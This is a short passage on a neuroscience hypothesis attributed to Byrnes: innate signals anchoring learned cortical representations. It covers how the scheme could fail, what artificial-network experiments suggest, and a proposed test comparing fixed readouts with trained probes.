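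The artificial experiments also suggest how this could fail. Even with 300 random anchors, networks lost much of their performance on fine distinctions, and a brain may have far fewer distinct innate signals. Each signal would also have to coincide with the right cortical activity. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming, the stored pattern could contain the daydream. Byrnes proposes that involuntary attention prevents this by turning the person's thoughts to the spider, and averaging over many occasions would reduce the remaining errors. Since the cortex keeps learning, the brain would also have to update old anchors, much as Maiorca and colleagues did for networks that learned to play games.

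Researchers could test the idea in artificial networks. They would fix the coefficients and a few crude detectors before training many networks from different seeds, then compare the fixed readout with a probe trained directly on each network.
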